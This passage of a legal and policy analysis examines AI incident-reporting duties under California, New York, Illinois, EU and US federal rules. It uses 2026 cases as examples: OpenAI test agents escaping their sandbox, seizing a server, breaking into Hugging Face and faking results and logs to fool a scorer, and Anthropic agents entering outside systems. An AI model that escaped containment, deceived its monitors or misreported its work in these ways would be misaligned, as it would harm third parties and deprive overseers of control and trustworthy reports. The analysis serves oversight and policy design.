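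But the agents' deception was mostly separate from their escape. They got past OpenAI's controls mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. They falsified records apparently to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But the agents expected the scorer to check for cheating, and such a check is a kind of monitoring in the ordinary sense. OpenAI was not running that check, but this may not matter, because the law covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring and does not clearly require the deception to succeed.

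The text of the law supports Arnold and Llerena's narrow reading of the evaluation exception. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, whereas ExploitGym measured how well models could exploit software flaws. If every evaluation counted, a model's deception of its developer during an arithmetic test would be exempt from reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* differs, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

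The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that better hacking by autonomous agents raises the potential consequences, but so do most improvements in AI. They also thought that a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries was far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. One could reasonably reply that an unsupervised cyberattack by hundreds of cooperating agents is close to what the legislature had in mind. But the deceptive conduct itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and the false entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests.

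So the breach probably does not meet the definition, though the case for reporting it is stronger than it looked in July. A cautious company could have filed a report anyway and explained its doubts.

California's officials reached the same conclusion, apparently with less hesitation. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The outside investigators published their findings on falsified transcripts 16 days later, so Snow may not have had the best evidence of deception when he spoke.

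The office later defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, and a report of a stolen laptop, for example, would teach the state little about AI. But the company's own agents carried out this attack without being instructed to, and the office did not explain in either statement how it applied the deception category. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing and KQED's article both omit that category when summarising the duty.

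The office's view may not be final. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue for penalties under the law, has announced an investigation into the hack.

### When the clock starts

Under section 22757.13 of California's code, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only counts from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief.

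The difference matters when a company is still investigating. Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday in which a model appears to have lied to the system that monitors it. They spend ten days ruling out a software fault before concluding that the model did lie. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours may have started that Monday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only after the ten days, though a regulator might disagree.

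A reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the reportable event. The Hugging Face breach could have qualified only as deception, so the deadline would have run from when OpenAI learned about the deception. That might have been after 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If so, the deadline would have been later than 4 August in California, and later than 23 July under a 72-hour rule.

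All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, once it finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its value as an early warning. An agent that had taken over the pumps at a water plant would not trigger it if the agent had not deceived its developer or hurt anyone yet. In most cases, the 24-hour rule will matter only when somebody has already been hurt and others are still in danger. It is safest to file the ordinary report as well as this warning.

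### What the report must contain

The required report is very short. California and New York provide for four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Illinois expressly requires the first three in a developer's report and puts the question about internal use on its reporting form. In California, developers file through a secure online portal. Members of the public can use it too, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

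The description of the Hugging Face breach might have said only that agents under test left their sandbox and broke into another company's servers, and that that company locked them out. The list does not require the developer to name the model, estimate the number of agents, explain the cause or keep its logs.

Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know but such a report would leave out: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how the test models differed from those on sale, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and when the company planned to restart its tests. The outside investigators later answered some of these questions, but only because OpenAI invited them in.

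A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, but none of the three laws requires one. New York could change this fairly easily. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident.

The state may still learn of an event that isn't reportable. Large frontier developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, although Illinois does not require one until 2028. A compliance officer should therefore check the company's framework as well as the statute, because if the company has committed there to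 telling the authorities about a wider class of events, breaking that commitment can be a violation.

### What the definition misses

Near misses are the largest gap. For example, OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that the agents had taken over Artifactory. A report at that point could have prompted questions about the agents' behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face began, but nobody had been hurt, and an official would have struggled to fit the event into any category. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* counts near misses as incidents for its own analysis, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

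The state laws' definition of a critical safety incident doesn't depend on whether a model has been released, and the reporting forms include questions about internal use. The common complaint that the laws don't cover models in internal use is therefore only partly right. The main obstacle to reporting these models' failures is the requirement for harm. A model under test has less contact with the public than a released one, so its failures are less likely to injure anyone, even when they reveal a serious weakness.

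Anthropic's representative Kyla Guru told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The review found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had got into real organisations' systems. The models mistook those systems for part of the exercise, so they were not trying to deceive anyone. On that account, none of the three cases fits any of the categories.

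If a bank uses a developer's model as an agent and the agent deceives the bank's staff to avoid their supervision, the deception category does not apply, because the agent has not deceived the developer. The bank has no duty to report the failure under these laws, even though it has the best evidence.

Open-weight models widen this gap. A developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but it cannot see what happens when other people run them on their own computers. Whoever runs the model has the logs but usually has no duty to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model.

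Matias and Zhang also object to using computing power as the threshold. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They would instead consider how much autonomy a system has, where people use it and which tools it can operate. Their account of New York's law mentions regular audits, which the current version does not require, but their argument about thresholds does not depend on this.

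California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but New York's reporting section has no such provision. This encouragement applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, so it does not cover a start-up that builds agents on a smaller model.

The hardest gap to close is that someone may have to investigate a failure to learn whether it must be reported, because the duty can depend on whether the model deceived its developer or its behaviour showed increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require a company to have this information before reporting, because the purpose of a report is to produce it. The Hugging Face case supports their argument, since the strongest evidence of deception came from a voluntary investigation that ended in August. New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring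 only a reasonable belief, but their laws set no minimum level of investigation, so a company that looks less closely may never form that belief.

### Why lawmakers set the threshold high

The narrowness was largely deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators cut back several parts of the bill to address opposition, mainly from business and technology groups. Among other changes, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm, and removed foundation models below the computing threshold.

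In 2026, New York's legislature repealed its original, wider definition of a reportable failure and adopted California's categories. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original version, which covered a frontier model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, theft of its weights, unauthorised use and the critical failure of technical controls. Each incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but harm did not need to have occurred.

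One argument for a high threshold is that writing reports during an emergency takes engineers away from fixing the problem. Another is that officials might miss an important report among many trivial ones. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a rule that covered every unexpected act could overwhelm a small state office.

The more serious argument is that if reporting brings bad publicity or an investigation, a wider duty gives companies a reason to search less carefully for failures. Anthropic found its three cases because it searched its logs, and a company that had not done so would have had nothing to disclose. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company required to share its risk assessments has an incentive to do fewer or weaker ones if the law sets no minimum standard for them. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law already gives some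 parties a reason to avoid reporting.

These arguments support careful design more than they support the present threshold. A report with three or four short items takes very little work to file. Arnold and Llerena also note that if companies have to report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will mostly learn what it already knows. The threshold also makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with California's law.

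### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance research organisation in September 2026, offers the fullest set of changes. It makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
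- require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would make more events reportable, and most of the others concern what happens afterwards. They work better together. Requiring companies to report near misses without a safe harbour would strengthen their incentive not to look for them, and an investigation is of limited use if the company has already overwritten the logs.

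In a narrower proposal, OpenAI called on California on 21 August 2026 to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The amendment would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would allow some reports before any damage occurred. A duty to monitor would also help with the incentive problem, since a company could no longer avoid reporting by not looking for incidents.

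But OpenAI's wording closely fits the failure the company had just suffered. It would exclude attacks by agents on only their developer's systems, and harm that involved no break-in. The table roughly compares how each definition would treat four events from 2026, assuming the models passed the computing threshold.

| Event | Current state definition | New York's repealed definition | OpenAI's amendment | GovAI's first two recommendations |
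|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take control of its own Artifactory server | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Yes, at least as a near miss |
| Anthropic's model sends the police a false murder tip | No | Probably not | No | Depends how lawmakers define harm |

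Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report more kinds of events when each report takes less work. Companies would send a brief notice about a wide range of events, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but other events could trigger one too. The law could limit more demanding disclosures to narrow categories, and let companies report less urgent events periodically or in anonymised form.

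This seems the best answer to worries about cost and noise, because officials could ask for more detail only when a notice concerned them. The state office would still need someone who could tell which notices were important. Matias and Zhang add that reporting needs common standards and cheaper infrastructure, which would help smaller companies most.

California cannot make such a change quickly. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to change it on its own initiative. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the 2026 session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the change could pass in time. New York's AI office can consider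 additional reporting requirements without a new statute, but it is not clear that it could use this power to require reports of events outside the four categories.

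## Reporting a failure in the European Union

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report AI failures. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose, such as choosing staff or scoring borrowers. Article 55(1)(c) covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

Both duties concern "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

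- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 sets fixed time limits. Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay", but developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also accept fixed limits. The table compares the limits in Article 73 and the Code. The Code's figures come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

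| Event | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
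| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Updates every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

### What Article 73 requires

The time limits in Article 73 are maximums, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If it confirms the link on day three, it cannot wait until day 15. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

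The words "directly or indirectly" are broad. If software misses a tumour on a scan and a doctor who relies on it sends the patient home, the software's error has indirectly harmed the patient, even though the doctor made the decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidance on Article 73, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the draft addresses this phrase. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts ordinary faults such as misclassification, a drop in accuracy and downtime.

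The duty to report applies only to harm that has already happened. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the duty as also covering events that "may cause" harm, which is wider than the definition in the Act.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred, so an incident in four countries requires four reports. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it takes any measures. If the incident is a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission.

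A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. Under the draft guidance, the duty passes to the deployer when the provider has not answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", and a bank that builds a credit-scoring system only for its own use has not clearly placed it on any market. A later paragraph of the article refers to systems placed on the market "or put into service", so lawmakers probably meant to include the bank, but the bank could still argue that it has no duty to report.

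### When the duty takes effect

The European Union's amending regulation, 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which set out which systems are high-risk, what requirements those systems must meet, and what their providers and deployers must do. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is part of, certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

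Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its original application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Formally, providers of high-risk systems have had to report serious incidents since then.

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, explains how the Commission reads this kind of mismatch. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply until section 1 does. Until then, duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. The slides concerned the proposal, and their example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The same reasoning fits Article 73 equally well, and the final regulation kept the structure it depends on.

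Other sources describe the date differently. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, dates the reporting duty to December 2027 and August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* records the duty as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. That matches the article's formal date, but it is hard to see which provider could owe a report while the test for a high-risk system is suspended. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, but it is the most convincing one. The timing of the deployer's duty is clearer because that duty is in Article 26, which is part of the postponed chapter.

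The amended Article 111(2) is less noticed but may matter for longer. It exempts systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, unless their design later changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting those rules. A hiring tool that a firm launches in November 2027 and leaves essentially unchanged might therefore never come under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

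The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September 2025 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) and invited comments until 7 November. A proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union that November still listed the guidance as in preparation. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka, writing after the postponement, still lists the document as a draft.

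### An example: six months of unlawful rejections

Suppose the supermarket chain's software, which marks down applicants with a gap in employment, first goes on sale in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The supermarket starts using it on 1 March. In September, it notices that the software has been rejecting mothers returning to work far more often than other equally skilled applicants, which turns out to be unlawful discrimination.

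The software firm is the provider, so it must report the failure to the market surveillance authority in the supermarket's country. The supermarket must tell the software firm at once and must also tell the authorities. The company that trained the underlying language model does not have to report under Article 73, because it did not provide the hiring system.

The Act does not define awareness, so the point at which it begins is harder to determine. The table shows how much the deadline depends on that point.

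| Date in 2028 | What happens | Latest reporting date if awareness begins here |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | The supermarket's analyst finds the pattern | 19 September |
| 6 September | The supermarket tells the software firm | 21 September |
| 14 September | The software firm reproduces the result | 29 September |
| 20 September | Lawyers confirm that the rejections were unlawful | 5 October |

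No deadline runs from 1 March, because nobody knew of the problem then. The last date in the table would be difficult to defend, since a provider could postpone its duty by prolonging its legal review. The first date is possible, because Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. That phrase may refer only to cases where the deployer does the reporting, but a careful software firm would still work to 19 September and require its customers by contract to pass on such findings within a day.

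The limit could also be as short as two days if the failure is a "widespread infringement", which includes the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. This may apply if retailers in three countries use the tool and it treats mothers the same way in each. The firm should therefore check its other customers before starting a long search for the cause.

The Act allows an incomplete first report where that is necessary to meet the deadline, but does not list what the report must contain. The Commission's draft template has five sections, the first of which cover administrative information, the system and the incident, according to OlarteMoure. A sensible first report in this case would give:

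- the names of the two companies, and the version of the tool;
- the period of the rejections, and a rough number of people affected;
- the right at stake, and why the firm suspects the tool;
- the date on which each company learned of the problem;
- whether the tool is still ranking applicants;
- what the firm does not yet know, and when it expects to complete the report.

The supermarket can stop using the tool immediately, because doing so does not alter it. The software firm must inform the authority before it changes the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. Both companies should also stop deleting records automatically. The Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, so by 4 September they may already have lawfully deleted the logs of the earliest rejections.

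Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the women whom the tool rejected.

### The most powerful models and the AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) has applied since August 2025, and the postponement did not affect it. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also report possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, inform national authorities. Latham & Watkins treat this as a separate duty that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not address.

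Reports under the Code have their own template. According to act legal, it has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code expects all three. A provider may group several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest.

The Code cannot change the Act. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", though a provider may rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that has not signed the Code must still report, but has no fixed deadlines.

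The 2026 regulation also sends some reports about high-risk systems to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, and when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems provided by financial institutions. If the developer of the language model had sold the hiring tool itself, its report would go to the AI Office.

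The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its tool turns away applicants in Spain, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the rule doesn't require it to inform the Spanish one. In the December 2025 slides, the Commission estimated that its wider supervisory role would require 53 more full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

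### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

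It is unclear whether the breach caused any of the four outcomes listed in the Act. It killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Agents stole private code and gained control of a computing cluster, which might amount to serious harm to property, but the Act does not define how much harm is serious. The agents' access to passwords and other data might also have breached data protection law. The case for reporting is clearer under the Code, whose five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. If the time ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, a report under that category was due by 25 July. A signatory that ignored the category would break its commitment, even if the Act's four outcomes did not clearly cover the event.

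Article 55 may not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Only a small share of the agents ran on a model already on sale. If all of them had run on the research model, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply at all. It would be strange if the duty to report an attack by hundreds of agents depended on the few that ran on a commercial product.

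On balance, the case for a duty to report is stronger in the EU than in California, where the breach had to involve deception or far greater damage. OpenAI was right to file, because the main uncertainty was whether the harm was "serious", and an authority can judge that better with a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

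### Overlap with other reporting duties

One failure can fall under several EU laws. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU legislation, Article 73 of the AI Act limits its reports on Annex III systems to breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. A provider therefore reports an injury caused by a diagnostic tool through the medical device system, but may also have to report under the AI Act if the tool's poor performance for patients of one ethnic group is unlawful.

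Article 73 does not directly cover AI in cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into this group. The Commission must now write an equivalent of Article 73 into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Security failures have shorter deadlines. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers of products with digital elements have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

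If agents broke into Artifactory now, JFrog, which makes it, might have to file such a report. But the Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one used by a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether a misbehaving test agent counts as one. The shortest reporting deadline will usually come from a law that does not mention AI, so a company should prepare one factual account of an incident that it can adapt for each authority.

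### What the EU regime catches and what it misses

The European definition's main strength is that it covers fundamental rights, which the American state laws omit. AI systems that deny people jobs, loans or benefits can do a great deal of damage without physically injuring anyone.

The Act also does more to make companies look for failures. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, which makes it harder to avoid reporting failures by never checking for them. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

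The EU's reporting rules, like the American laws, do not cover near misses, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory server would probably not have been reportable on its own under them either.

The provider also investigates its own failures, and nobody has to bring in an independent investigator. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its records and appoint outside experts, but a serious incident does not oblige it to do any of these. The Code provides for outside evaluation of some models, which is a different task from finding out why a particular failure happened.

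Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to share the lessons with other companies. National authorities must notify the Commission of each serious incident, so it should eventually have a useful record of them. There are small signs of wider sharing. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society members, a review of technological developments that covered incidents. But if a fault in a Warsaw company's hiring tool causes a serious incident, a developer in Lyon whose tool has the same fault has no guarantee of hearing about it.

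Industry's main complaint is that the terms are vague. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism that the Act defines words loosely or not at all, and that this confuses companies designing their reporting procedures. The complaint has some force, because three of the four outcomes depend on the word "serious" and the Act doesn't say how to measure it. The fundamental rights outcome has no threshold at all, so a single unlawful rejection could count. Precise figures would not necessarily be better, since California's are clear but exclude almost everything. Worked examples and a settled meaning of "aware" would help more, and the Commission can still provide both before the first reports on hiring and credit systems are due.

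## Reporting under US federal rules and in other countries

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older laws that can apply instead. Those laws cover an AI failure only when it harms investors or consumers or compromises personal data. Medical devices and automated cars have their own federal reporting systems.

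### What existing American law catches

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. After discovering an incident, the company may not unreasonably delay deciding whether it is material.

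The SEC's definition of an incident concerns danger to the company's own systems and information. If a listed developer's agents break into a listed hospital group's systems during testing and copy patient records, the hospital group has suffered a cybersecurity incident and must disclose it if it is material. The developer might not have to report under this rule if its own systems are unharmed, even though its agents did the damage. It might have to report if the agents also took over its servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and investors would consider that important.

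All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. California and New York allow 30 days from discovery, while many other states set no fixed deadline but require notice without unreasonable delay. The duty normally falls on the company that held the data. The hospital group would therefore have to notify its patients, and the developer would have to notify people only if the breach exposed data it held itself. If the agents had stolen only source code, these laws would not require any notice.

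The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella suggest that this could cover a developer that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. For example, a company might advertise that its test agents cannot reach the internet after its engineers have seen them do it. But this power does not require anyone to file a report, and the FTC has less to challenge if a developer says little about its safeguards.

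Congress created a broader reporting duty for critical infrastructure operators in 2022. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but the duty needs a detailed rule before it takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting White House review.

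Anthropic told the government about the 20 visa applications that its agents filed on a live State Department website, even though none of these laws covered them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the department said its systems were never compromised. There was no data breach to report, and investors would probably not have considered 20 incomplete forms important. Unless Anthropic had promised that its agents could not do this, the FTC had no obvious case. The applications don't fit the state definitions of a critical safety incident either, because nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive their developer.

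### The White House task force's demand

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump formed in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI. Gold reports that the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately. Hoefer says companies must also disclose incidents immediately. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

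This statement does not create a legal duty, because a White House task force cannot bind private companies without a statute or a regulation made under one. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Reporters covering the demand mention no deadline in hours and no specific penalty.

Companies still had reasons to take it seriously. One of the task force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the FTC, which can take companies to court. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration had also said it preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, although some experts doubt that existing American law covers agents that act on their own. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects disputes over who should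 pay.

Relying on lawsuits makes candid reporting riskier. Hoefer points out that a good incident report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need that information to prevent similar failures, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove the company was at fault. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to report as little as possible.

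*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at the 15 October meeting and put Emil Michael, a vice chair and senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

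### The federal practices for control incidents

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published much more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

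The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An event counts whether it happens during development, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

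A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent under test searches for a way onto the internet and finds an unguarded connection, but the run ends before the agent can use it. The agent has done no damage, but the company now knows that the connection exists and that its agents look for ways onto the internet.

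The definitions distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system oversteps its limits, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. If an attacker hides a malicious instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The table applies the distinction to several cases.

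| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents take control of its own Artifactory server | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's agents file visa applications on a live website | Probably | Probably not |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent obeys a hidden instruction from an attacker and leaks files | No | Yes |

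This definition is much wider than the ones in California, New York and Illinois, because it requires neither injury nor deception. It would probably also cover the three cases in which Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The agencies mention agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error, and a mistaken internet connection is a good example.

But the agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They leave a common severity score to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime, so two companies could classify the same event differently. A company may also have to investigate before it can tell whether an attacker directed its agent.

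The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the preparation is ordinary security, such as giving agents only the access they need. Some of it closely matches what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies advise companies to:

- use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible;
- block channels that agents could use to coordinate without permission;
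- assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws;
- let outsiders report incidents to the company.

OpenAI's Artifactory would have failed the first two of these.

According to Hoefer's summary, a company should respond to an incident by preserving the evidence, reconstructing what its agents did, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. It should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to alter the record of their message board, but would not have exposed the results some of them faked.

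Before restarting, the company should verify and strengthen its containment. OpenAI's repairs to Artifactory failed within a day of the July restart. A company that followed this practice would test its repairs before restarting by attacking them or having someone else do it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want senior executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart.

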